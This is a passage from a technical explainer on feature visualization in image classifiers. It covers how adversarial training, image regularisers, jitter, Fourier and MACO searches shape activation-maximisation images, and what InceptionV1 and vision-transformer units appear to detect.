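If sensitivity to small changes is to blame, a network without it should give clearer images. Adversarial training produces such networks. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises

E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss. In practice, the program searches for a very harmful small change to each training image, applies it, and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered image correctly.

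Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 and ran the same search on each. Starting from photographs or random noise, they maximised the activation of single neurons in the layer just before the output, with no constraint to make the result look natural. On the standard network, the activation rose easily, but the image often still resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. On the robust network, recognisable features appeared. A given neuron produced the same concept from different starting images, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that excited the neuron most.

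In a related experiment, they altered one photograph until its activations in that layer matched those of another. The result often still looked like the first photograph when they used the standard network, but resembled the second when they used the robust one. When they limited how far the pixels could move, small changes brought the standard network's activations close to the target. The robust network's activations did not come close even at distances well beyond the ε used in training, so the training had also changed the network's behaviour farther from its training images.

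Both versions had the same number of inputs and the same strides and pooling, so these alone don't make a plain search produce static. The result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues well. In their two-cloud model, adversarial training makes the classifier act as if every feature varied more than it does. For illustration, adding 1 to both variances in the example above changes the weights from 1 and 10 to about 0.5 and 0.1. The search then mostly changes the broad brightness, which is where the classes differ most.

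But adversarial training removes sensitivity to small changes whatever causes that sensitivity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of non-robust features. For a weighted sum, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training on the worst changes amounts to subtracting ε times the total size of the weights from the score for the correct class. With weights of 0.01 on 150,528 inputs, this penalty is the same 5.9 as before. The training therefore discourages large numbers of small weights that add up, whether or not they reflect real patterns in photographs. It may also lead the network to learn weights that even out the grid pattern caused by its strides. Engstrom and colleagues' experiment can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

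Robust networks also give clearer class images. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) starts with random images, drawn from a separate distribution for each class, and changes them to maximise a robust classifier's score for that class. The starting images may therefore have already carried some information about the class. On ImageNet, the resulting images had a higher Inception Score than those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. The Inception Score is high when a classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes.

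The Inception Score is weak evidence of quality for images made by maximising a classifier's output. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) reports that gradient ascent from random images reached 986 out of a possible 1,000. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On this measure, the robust classifier's images scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. The robust classifier's images were therefore much clearer than static but still noticeably less realistic than photographs.

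A clear picture from a robust network shows what that network responds to, but it can't be used to interpret a standard network of the same design, which may respond to other patterns.

### Shared patterns and quirks of one network

Later work disagrees about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides small predictive patterns into those that look meaningless alone but are tied to recognisable features and those that are artefacts of the dataset. The first kind could make the static more meaningful than it looks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account of Ilyas and colleagues, and describes the non-robust features in their kind of dataset as always noise-like and meaningless to humans.

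Some adversarial examples may not involve predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, citing examples that Preetum Nakkiran built. A new network trained on those examples could not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

Showing the image to a separately trained network can help distinguish a pattern that predicts the class in photographs from a quirk of the first network's weights. Only the pattern should affect both networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit classifiers of the same design on separate halves of the data. Adversarial changes made for the first classifier, enlarged to an average size of 0.1, caused a 43% error rate on the second, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

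Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images, generated from formulas, on each of two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The two networks gave the same top label to about 64% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance, but both were at least 99% confident for only about 6% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on the top label around 20% of the time. These images seem to exploit some patterns that networks share and some that are specific to one network. Pixel-level static may transfer less well, since it lacks the large, regular shapes of the formula images.

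Researchers normally remove the static by restricting the search to smoother or more natural images. Ilyas and colleagues object that such restrictions hide features that standard networks use to classify photographs. If they are right, a cleaned-up image is easier to read partly because it leaves out some of what the unit responds to.

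## Adding hand-made constraints

Restricting the search hides some of what a unit responds to, but a person can learn almost nothing from the static that an unrestricted search tends to produce. Ideally the search would consider only natural images. As *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out, natural images are hard to define in an algorithm, so researchers instead favour images with simple properties of natural ones, such as smoothness.

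One way to add a constraint is to subtract a penalty R(x) from the activation:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x_t − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x_t

The other is to apply an operation r, such as a slight blur, to the image after each step:

x_(t+1) = r(x_t + ε · ∂a/∂x_t)

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues chose the operation r because it is more general than a penalty. It need not match the gradient of any penalty.

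### The L2 penalty

The L2 penalty is the term λ‖x‖² that Simonyan and colleagues subtracted from the logit. Its gradient is 2λx, so each step multiplies the image by slightly less than one. Yosinski and colleagues write this as

r(x) = (1 − θ) · x

and call it decay. Zero again stands for the average training image, so decay pulls the picture towards it. With θ = 0.3, a pixel that receives no more gradient loses half its value in two steps. With θ = 0.0001 this takes about 6,900 steps.

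The penalty prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. Raising one pixel value from 0 to 10 adds 100 to the sum of squares, as much as raising a hundred pixel values from 0 to 1.

Penalising the sum of squared pixel values does little to reduce static, because the sum does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. The rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both have a sum of squares of 2, although the first changes at every pixel and the second changes only once.

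### Total variation

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The two rows have the same mean, 0.5, but different scores:

- 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- 0, 0, 1, 1 scores 0 + 1 + 0 = 1

For a colour image, with channel c, row i and column j, the formula is

TV(x) = Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j √[(x_(c,i+1,j) − x_(c,i,j))² + (x_(c,i,j+1) − x_(c,i,j))²]

A gradual ramp of 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 also scores 1, so the penalty doesn't favour a soft edge over a sharp one. If it added up squared differences instead, the sharp edge would still score 1 but the ramp would score only ⅓, so the search would tend to blur edges.

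Total variation removes static, but it also penalises real fine texture. In one colour channel of a 224 × 224 image, a single vertical edge from top to bottom has a total variation of 224, while vertical stripes one pixel wide have a total variation of 49,952. The image synthesised for a unit that detects fur or fabric may therefore contain too little of that texture.

### Blurring the image or the gradient

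A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Its effect is easiest to calculate for waves, patterns that rise and fall regularly across the image. An ideal blur of width σ pixels multiplies a wave that repeats every P pixels by

exp(−2π²σ²/P²)

A blur with a width of 1 leaves 0.7% of a wave that repeats every two pixels, the fastest possible, and 93% of a wave that repeats every 16. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring as a frequency-dependent L2 penalty, since it shrinks every wave but shrinks the fast ones more.

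Even a small blur has a large effect when it is repeated. In their 2014 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues applied a blur with a radius of only 0.3 after every step. If that radius is the width σ, one blur leaves 64% of the highest-frequency wave, but ten leave about 1%. Yosinski and colleagues relied on this accumulation to save time, blurring only every fourth step in three of their four recommended settings.

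Blurring reduces noise but also softens real edges. A bilateral filter preserves those edges better because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour.

Another option is to blur the gradient and leave the image alone:

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · blur(∂a/∂x_t)

Suppose the gradient is the same at every step, as it is for a single first-layer filter. If the program blurs the image with a width of 1, the fastest wave never exceeds 0.7% of what one unblurred step would add, however long the search runs. If it blurs the gradient instead, each step adds that 0.7%, so after 1,000 steps the wave is about seven times as strong as one unblurred step would make it. Blurring the gradient therefore lets a fine pattern form if the gradient keeps adding to it, but it also lets static build up in a long search.

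### Clearing the background

Decay and blurring still leave faint patterns all over the image, because almost every pixel has a non-zero gradient and can raise the activation a little. Yosinski and colleagues tried two operations to remove them. One sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero, meaning the average image. The other does this to the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Measuring each contribution exactly would take 51,529 runs of the network for their 227 × 227 images, so they estimate it from one gradient:

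contribution of a pixel ≈ |Σ_c x_c · ∂a/∂x_c|

where the sum runs over the pixel's three colours.

They varied each constraint from none to strong. Too much decay made the search fail, and too much clipping made the images harder to interpret. They then tried 300 random combinations and kept four:

| Decay θ | Blur width | Blur every | Smallest pixels cleared | Least useful pixels cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
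| 0 | 0.5 | 4 steps | 50% | none |
| 0.3 | none | never | 20% | none |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 steps | none | none |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 steps | none | 90% |

For the "gorilla" output, the first setting showed a few important regions, the second showed fine detail, and the third gave broad, smooth shapes. Yosinski and colleagues judged the third the best single choice. All four images come from the same output neuron, so they differ because of the constraints and the random starts. The researchers therefore recommend looking at all four together, which helps avoid mistaking the style of one setting for a property of the neuron.

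### Random shifts, rotations and rescaling

Another approach is to change the image slightly at random before each step, for example by shifting it a few pixels (often called jitter), rotating it a few degrees or rescaling it. Over many steps the search then maximises the average activation over these transformations τ:

x* = argmax E[a(τ(x))]

This removes static because fine patterns depend on exact alignment. The table compares a filter that matches alternating pixels with one that matches a single edge. Each filter's preferred pattern extends past the filter on both sides, and the program shifts the pattern by one pixel.

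| Filter weights | Preferred pattern | Score in place | Score after a shift either way | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | −2 | −0.67 |
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |

A one-pixel shift reverses the alternating pattern's score, so drawing that pattern doesn't improve the result when the search uses jitter, while the edge still scores well. Shifts also spread the stride-induced grid over different pixels.

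Jitter doesn't smear the picture the way blurring does, and *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* reports that it gave sharper, more vivid results. *Feature Visualization* found that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a general constraint on high frequencies.

Transformations don't prevent repetition, since a picture with five dog faces still excites the unit after a small shift, just as a picture with one does. Large rotations can also hide a unit's real preferences. If the image has to excite the unit at every angle, it can't show that the unit prefers vertical edges.

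### Searching in Fourier space

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. The Fourier transform F calculates the strength and position of each wave, and the inverse transform F⁻¹ adds the waves up to give the image again. *Feature Visualization* searches over the waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where z holds one complex number per wave, w holds a fixed weight per wave, and ⊙ multiplies them one by one. The weights are larger for low frequencies, which are much stronger than high ones in photographs.

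The weights matter more than the Fourier transform, which only rotates the coordinates and perhaps rescales them. Without the weights, plain gradient ascent on z takes essentially the same steps as gradient ascent on the pixels. A wave with weight w has strength w·z in the image. The gradient for z is therefore w times the gradient for the wave, and a change in z changes the wave by w times that amount, so each step changes the wave in proportion to w². If w is 1/frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency grows a hundred times more slowly. *Feature Visualization* used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each number separately, so the difference in its images would be closer to tenfold.

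Colours need similar treatment. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together, but a search over pixels can change each one separately, which gives garish colours. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training images and searches over three new values that vary independently. A Cholesky decomposition of the covariance matrix Σ supplies the conversion:

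Σ = L·Lᵀ, colour = L·u

where u holds the new values. Each plain gradient step then changes the colour by Σ times the ordinary gradient. For two colours with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, a gradient of (1, 1), which makes both brighter, becomes (1.9, 1.9). A gradient of (1, −1), which drives them apart, becomes (0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as colour contrast.

Like gradient blurring, this is a form of preconditioning, which changes how fast the search moves in each direction but not which images score highest. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it also acts as a constraint. If it only sped up the search, it would lead to the same image as an ordinary search, but this is hard to test because neither seems to converge in practice. With every other constraint off, the preconditioner still appeared to reduce high-frequency patterns. It may lead the search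 to a different local maximum, or the patterns may not have had time to grow. Checking the image at several stages can help distinguish the two, because patterns that keep growing late in the search suggest the second explanation.

### MACO: fixing the spectrum

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, report that the Fourier method fails on modern networks, however many random transformations they add. They used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides the image into square patches and relates them to one another. These images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this with older networks such as VGG, and they suspect that the weights w can't suppress the high frequencies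 in very deep networks.

Their method, MACO, takes away the search's control over frequency. It writes each wave as

z = r · e^(iφ)

where the magnitude r is the strength of the wave and the phase φ is its position. MACO sets r to the average magnitude of that wave over a set of photographs and searches only over φ:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))]

This still leaves the search a lot of freedom. An edge appears where waves of many frequencies rise at the same place, and the phase of each wave determines where it rises. Fel and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase.

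MACO's constraint is stricter than the fixed image length used by Erhan and colleagues, because it fixes the energy at each frequency. This also fixes the L2 penalty, so there is no weight λ to tune.

The program adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value and crops the image at random, keeping about a quarter of it on average. The search takes 256 steps. Fel and colleagues also average the gradients over the search to find the areas that mattered most and make the rest of the picture transparent.

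With 500 images per method on three networks, MACO's Fréchet Inception Distances were 231, 242 and 313, against 250, 258 and 318 for the Fourier method, so its images were only slightly closer to photographs on this measure. The difference was larger when other networks classified the images. Six separately trained classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a ResNet, but only 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. In a test with 174 people, MACO images helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would excite a unit more. The Fourier images gave no significant advantage over having no synthetic image.

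Results for FlexiViT, another vision transformer, suggest that the fixed spectrum isn't enough by itself:

| Method | Fréchet distance | Logit reached |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO without either | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without any | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without random transformations, MACO did slightly worse than the Fourier method on the Fréchet distance, but slightly better on a second measure of realism. Most of the improvement came from combining the fixed spectrum with crops and noise. The crops may encourage repetition, because an image that has to excite the unit from a random quarter scores better with parts of the object in every quarter. Fel and colleagues mention repeated patterns as a common problem, and the transparency hides only the less important ones.

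The fixed spectrum can also misrepresent what excites a unit. Regular stripes concentrate their energy in a few waves, but MACO must include every wave at its average strength, so it can't draw stripes on a plain background. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some features, including spurious ones.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the claim that MACO was the first method to make the technique work on large modern networks without a learned image model. However, in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used an ordinary Fourier search with random shifts, rotations and rescaling. They ran it for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks, including a ResNet, and on a vision transformer. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug", though the transformer's images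 were more diffuse. It therefore seems too strong to say that the older method "fails", but MACO may still be better, because Zhu and Cangelosi judged their images by eye and didn't compare them with MACO's.

### Constraints as assumptions about likely images

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues puts these methods into one framework. The probability of an image x together with a class y is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

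This is the product whose logarithm justified the log-softmax target. A search can follow the gradients of log p(x) and log p(y|x) separately:

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε₁ · ∂log p(y = c|x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ · ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + N(0, ε₃²)

The first of the three added terms moves the image towards class c, and the second moves it towards realistic images in general. The third is random noise, which helps the search find varied results. An unconstrained search sets ε₂ and ε₃ to zero, so it effectively treats every array of pixels as equally likely.

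L2 decay follows from assuming that pixel values have a Gaussian distribution around the average image:

p(x) ∝ exp(−‖x‖²/2σ²)

log p(x) = −‖x‖²/2σ² + constant

∂log p(x)/∂x = −x/σ²

With ε₁ = 1, no noise and λ = ε₂/σ², the update becomes

x_(t+1) = (1 − λ) · x_t + ∂log p(y = c|x_t)/∂x_t

which multiplies the image by 1 − λ at each step, as decay does. The derivation also shows why decay leaves static behind. In this distribution every pixel value varies independently, so a typical image drawn from it is static.

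Other constraints correspond to other crude versions of p(x). A total variation penalty with weight 1 means p(x) ∝ exp(−TV(x)), which makes the row 0, 0, 1, 1 about 7.4 times as likely as 0, 1, 0, 1. MACO in effect gives zero probability to any image without the average spectrum and treats all phases as equally likely.

The survey also counts jitter, rotation and rescaling as versions of p(x), but they fit that description less well. These transformations change the activation term, and the images they favour depend on the network, whereas p(x) should be the same for every network. Most searches also maximise a logit instead of log p(y|x). The framework is more useful for seeing what a constraint assumes than for describing these searches exactly.

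### A complete recipe

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, gives a current recipe that combines several of these constraints in an ordinary search over pixels. His target is a sparse autoencoder feature. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to describe the 512 activations just before the output of a ResNet-18 using few active components. If φ_l(x) is the activation of component l, the search maximises

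φ_l(x) − λ_L2 · ‖x‖² − λ_TV · TV(x)

The procedure is:

1. Choose a component. Flovik takes one with a strong average activation on photographs of a class, such as "golf ball".
2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Make a working copy and add a 16-pixel border with the value 0.5.
4. Shift the copy at random, by 8 pixels in Flovik's setting.
5. Rescale it by a random percentage between −δ and +δ, and rotate it by a random angle between −θ and +θ.
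6. Crop the centre to 224 × 224 pixels.
7. Run the copy through the network and the autoencoder's encoder, and calculate the objective.
8. Backpropagate to the original image and take a gradient ascent step.
9. Repeat steps 3 to 8 for a fixed number of rounds.

For the golf ball component, round shapes emerged from the noise first and the dimpled texture followed.

Flovik's description leaves δ, θ, the step size, the number of rounds and both penalty weights to the user. *Feature Visualization* gives starting values for most of them: rescaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees, and 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. These values come from a search in Fourier space on InceptionV1, so they may not suit a search over pixels on another network. A Fourier-space version of this procedure stores z instead of the pixels, calculates x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z) before step 3, and updates z in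 step 8.

The remaining settings take trial and error. These signs help:

| Constraint | Too weak | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | A few extreme pixels dominate | The image fades to the average and the activation stays low |
| Total variation | Neighbouring pixels still look like static | Flat patches replace fur, stripes and other texture |
| Blurring the image | Static remains | All edges are soft |
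| Blurring the gradient, or Fourier weights | Static appears early | Only broad blobs form, even after many steps |
| Random transformations | Moving the finished image by a pixel makes the activation collapse | Fine detail disappears, or the image no longer shows a preferred angle or size |

First-layer filters are a useful check on the constraints, because their weights already show the patch that excites them most. If the recipe produces a soft smear for a filter known to detect fine edges, the constraints are too strong for that filter and may also be removing real detail from the images for deeper units. Settings that pass this check may still not suit deeper units, which often need more and larger transformations.

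### Local statistics only

According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, hand-made constraints match only the local statistics of natural images. Total variation compares neighbouring pixels, so cutting out a pepper's stalk and pasting it elsewhere changes the score only along the cuts. MACO's spectrum covers the whole image, but it doesn't determine how many peppers there are or whether their parts join up.

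Any larger structure has to come from the network being studied, and sometimes it does. In the images by Yosinski and colleagues, some beetles had a coherent structure more than 100 pixels long, in a picture only 227 pixels wide. But similar constraints also produced the scattered pieces of bell pepper, and in Zhu and Cangelosi's 2025 images, MobileNet's "ladybug" output still produced a cluster of ladybugs.

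## What the images show from the first layer to the last

InceptionV1 is a good network for following how this larger structure arises because researchers have studied its units individually. They sorted the 1,056 channels of its first five layers into families, such as curves and colour contrasts, using synthetic images, dataset examples and the weights connecting each unit to neighbouring layers. Some of the families are mainly convenient labels, and the researchers spent only a few minutes on many of the units.

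The layers called conv2d0 to conv2d2 are ordinary convolutions, and those called "mixed" are Inception modules:

| Layer | Channels | Largest receptive field | What the images mostly show |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 pixels | Edges, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 | Edges with either side dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | 59 | Curves, small circles, textures |
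| mixed3b | 480 | 91 | Object boundaries, spirals, fur, crude heads |
| mixed4a | 512 | 171 | Complex patterns |
| mixed4b and 4c | 512 each | Wider than the image | Parts of objects |
| mixed4d and 4e | 528 and 832 | Wider than the image | Whole objects |

The descriptions from mixed4a onwards follow *Feature Visualization*. Each module has filters of several widths, so many of its neurons have smaller receptive fields than those listed in the table.

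The early images look like textures partly because the target is usually a whole channel. A channel in conv2d0 has 12,544 neurons, so its image repeats the same small edge across the frame. An image for a single neuron shows just one edge, in a patch of 49 pixels.

### Edges and colour contrasts

Most filters in conv2d0 belong to one of two families. Gabor filters respond to an edge or a few parallel stripes at one orientation, and colour-contrast filters respond where one colour meets a nearly complementary one, such as blue next to yellow. Other image networks have the same two families in their first layer. InceptionV1's filters are messier than most, probably because the training signal reached the early layers poorly. The network predates several techniques that made deep networks easier to train.

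Gabor filters usually come in pairs, with one filter the negative of the other, and conv2d1 makes use of this. Suppose one filter is the 3 × 3 edge detector worked by hand earlier, with rows of (−1, 0, 1), and the other has rows of (1, 0, −1). A unit in the next layer adds up their activations:

| Patch | First filter | Second filter | Sum after the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark left, bright right | 3 | −3, cut to 0 | 3 |
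| Bright left, dark right | −3, cut to 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Evenly lit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit responds to a vertical edge whichever side is dark, much like a complex cell in the cat's visual cortex. Researchers call such units complex Gabor detectors. The pooling layer between conv2d0 and conv2d1 also makes them tolerant of small shifts in the edge's position.

This unit has two equally good preferred patches, but each run of gradient ascent reaches only one of them. If the right side of the starting noise is slightly brighter, the search brightens it further and produces an edge with a bright right side. A viewer could easily conclude that the unit needs the bright area on the right. Repeating the search from other random starts would show both versions.

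### Curves, boundaries and fur

The 3 × 3 filters of conv2d2 combine edges from neighbouring positions. About a quarter of its units prefer a single long line, and others respond to corners or tiny curves. In the synthetic images, the curves are visibly made of short straight segments, which are the Gabor patterns of the earlier layers. Texture units also become common in this layer, including some that prefer one texture on the left of the receptive field and another on the right.

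In mixed3a, the curves become smoother, and units for small circles, eyes and triangles appear. One family of units responds to the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights of such a unit are negative and come from colour detectors, so its activation is highest when none of them is active. Its image looks grey, but a unit unaffected by colour could produce a similar image, so the weights are needed to tell the two apart.

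Boundary detectors appear in mixed3b. Their images look like those of ordinary edge or curve detectors, but their weights show that they combine several cues. One cue comes from mixed3a units that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, a pattern that often occurs where an object stands in front of a blurred background. The boundary detectors respond to a change in colour or detail, largely regardless of its direction.

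Other mixed3b units respond to spirals, S-shapes or fur that parts like the hair on a person's head. An automatic method that compares units with a list of labelled concepts matched unit 372 most closely to cats, but the unit's image suggests that it detects whiskers pointing left. Many units in this layer have no short description. Some seem partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to much else.

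### How researchers checked the curve detectors

Layer mixed3b has ten curve detectors that respond most strongly to curves at different orientations. Their synthetic images show a curve with bright complementary colours on either side and short lines sticking out from it at right angles. Researchers tested in several ways whether these neurons really detect curves.

The first step was to search for images that excited a unit but differed from one another. Every image still showed curves, so the units probably don't respond equally strongly to something else.

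They then ran photographs through the network and concentrated on unit 379, which was active in 11% of cases. The photographs that excited it most contained curves like the one in its synthetic image. Curves that were too flat or slightly off in orientation excited it less. When the total before the cut-off was near zero, the photographs mostly showed straight lines or no arc at all. The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

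Many of the top photographs were of clocks, so the researchers checked whether the unit was detecting clocks. For each photograph, they multiplied the activation of each mixed3a neuron by its weight to get its exact contribution to the unit's total. They then synthesised an image that excited the same combination of mixed3a neurons. The images showed the curve in each photograph that had excited the unit.

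One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations, using four groups: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The groups separated well at high activations. But such activations are rare, and most positive responses are weak. To account for this, the researchers weighted each activation level by how much it contributed to the unit's average output:

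contribution of level a = a · p(a)

where p(a) is how often that level occurs. Curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that made the unit misfire. They had some support for this, since the contribution images revealed faint curves in photographs that the hand-sorting had missed. Even so, 45% is a lot to explain in this way.

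Drawn curves gave better evidence, because the researchers could change one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The unit responded most strongly to curves in a narrow range of orientations, but it responded to curves of many radii. Angles excited it less than curves did, though its response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference.

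The bright colours in the synthetic image therefore reflect only a slight preference, which the search pushed as far as it could. People often misread these pictures by taking a prominent property as a sign of a strong preference, when it may add only a little to the activation and carry no penalty in the search.

The drawings also showed that some barely visible changes in orientation or curvature altered the units' activation by several standard deviations. A curve detector can therefore still be sensitive to the kind of small change that causes adversarial examples.

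### Parts and whole objects

From mixed4a onwards, the images contain pieces of things people have names for. A name can still be misleading, as "dog's head" was for unit 143 of mixed4a. Four other units in that layer respond to larger versions of the contrast between fine detail and smoothness.

Unit 447 of mixed4c is a car detector. It receives input from wheel, window and car-body detectors in the previous layer. The weights from the wheel detectors are positive in the lower part of the filter and negative in the upper part, and the weights from the window detectors are the reverse. The activation is therefore highest for windows above wheels, and activation maximisation produces an image with that arrangement without any car-specific constraint.

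This layout holds only within the area the filter covers. The weights produce a high activation wherever windows appear above wheels, so an image optimised for the whole channel can contain several overlapping cars.

In mixed4d and mixed4e, many images show most of an animal or object. InceptionV1's final hidden layer does not have the clearest images. Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that he and his colleagues found almost no interpretable units there when they first studied the network. The images for the class outputs, one step later, again show recognisable objects.

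### Why the content changes

Receptive fields set a limit on what a unit can detect. To calculate them, let r be the width of a neuron's receptive field and j the distance, in image pixels, between the receptive fields of neighbouring neurons. A layer whose filters are k wide and move s positions at a time changes these to

r_new = r + (k − 1) · j

j_new = s · j

The calculation starts at the pixels, with r = 1 and j = 1. For CaffeNet, whose input is 227 pixels wide, it gives:

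| Layer | k | s | Receptive field r | Spacing j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | **11** | 4 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | **51** | 8 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 67 | 16 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | **99** | 16 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | **131** | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | **163** | 16 |

A neuron in the first layer receives input from about 0.2% of the image's area, and one in the fifth layer from about 52%. A dog's face 120 pixels wide can't fit into a receptive field in the third layer, whatever the weights are. The later layers have the smallest filters in the network, at 3 × 3, but each layer adds 32 pixels to the width of the receptive field because its filters' inputs are 16 pixels apart in the image.

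Pixels near the centre of a neuron's receptive field usually influence it more than those at the edge, because they are connected to it by more routes. If two layers each use a filter three pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time, a neuron in the second layer covers five pixels of the input. From one edge to the other, these pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the neuron. An image made for a single neuron therefore tends to be clearest in the middle.

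A unit needs a wide receptive field to detect large objects, but the network also has to combine simpler features. Training adjusts early filters only in ways that improve the final classification, so features tend to persist if later layers can use them. For example, detectors for fine detail next to smooth areas help find boundaries, which help the network recognise objects. InceptionV1 probably has so many fur detectors because ImageNet has so many classes of dog.

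Later units also respond to more varied patterns. Suppose a unit responds to an edge with either side dark, at any of the nine positions in a 3 × 3 pooling window. It responds to 2 × 9 = 18 patterns. If a unit in a later layer responds only when four such edges are present, one for each side of a square, it responds to 18⁴ = 104,976 combinations. Real units respond more strongly to some combinations than to others, but the number of images that excite them still grows very quickly with depth.

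A search produces only one of the images that strongly excite a unit. One image almost fully describes the first-layer edge filter. Deep in the network, the image is easier to recognise but covers a much smaller share of what the unit responds to, and the unit for an output class can respond to several quite different kinds of image.

### DeepDream at a low and a high layer

Google engineers published DeepDream in 2015. It applies the whole-layer target to a photograph instead of random noise, which makes the difference between layers easy to see. It usually works on a small version of the picture first, then enlarges it and continues, to create detail at several sizes.

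At a low layer, the photograph fills with strokes, ripples and small ornamental patterns. The scene remains recognisable because the units have small receptive fields and respond mainly to local texture. A tree trunk stays in place, for example, while an edge in it becomes a series of sharper parallel edges.

At a high layer, animals and buildings appear. A cloud that looks vaguely like a bird slightly excites units that detect birds. The search changes the cloud to excite them more, and their influence on the search grows as they become more active. After enough steps, the cloud has become a bird. Dogs' faces and eyes are especially common because more than a hundred of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds.

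### Residual networks and transformers

Residual networks, such as ResNet-50, add each block's output to its input:

y = x + g(x)

where x is the block's input and g(x) is what its filters compute. A channel in y contains the block's own contribution along with whatever earlier blocks put there, so an image that maximises it may mix simple and complex features. Maximising a channel of g(x) shows only what the block adds. The shortcut also means that some of the signal has passed through few filters, even late in the network.

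Vision transformers remove the architectural limit on receptive fields. A transformer might divide a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. An operation called attention can combine information from any of these patches in the first block, so a unit there can in principle respond to the whole image.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found that the images from vision transformers still progress from abstract patterns in early layers to objects in late ones, as in convolutional networks. This fits the similar ladybug images that Zhu and Cangelosi obtained from both types of network in 2025. The growth of the receptive field can't account for the progression in transformers, which suggests that combining simpler features matters more.

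Choosing a unit is harder in a transformer. Each block contains an attention step and a small fully connected network, which processes every patch with the same weights. Ghiasi and colleagues obtained clear images from the hidden neurons of this network, but not from the vectors that the attention step uses to compare patches. They also found that patches keep information about their position in the image until the last layer, which mixes information across patches much as average pooling does. The target can therefore be a neuron at one patch in most layers, but in the last layer the choice of patch matters little.

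CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions instead of sorting them into fixed classes, pose a different problem. Ghiasi and colleagues found that units in transformers trained this way respond more to ideas than to a particular appearance. A unit might respond to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name, and no single picture represents all of these well. This may be one reason researchers have reported poor results from activation maximisation on large CLIP models.

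### Units that respond to several subjects

Some units in ordinary classifiers also respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is unit 55 of mixed4e in InceptionV1, usually written 4e:55. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* reports that the researchers who described it in 2020 found that it responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". They called such units polysemantic.

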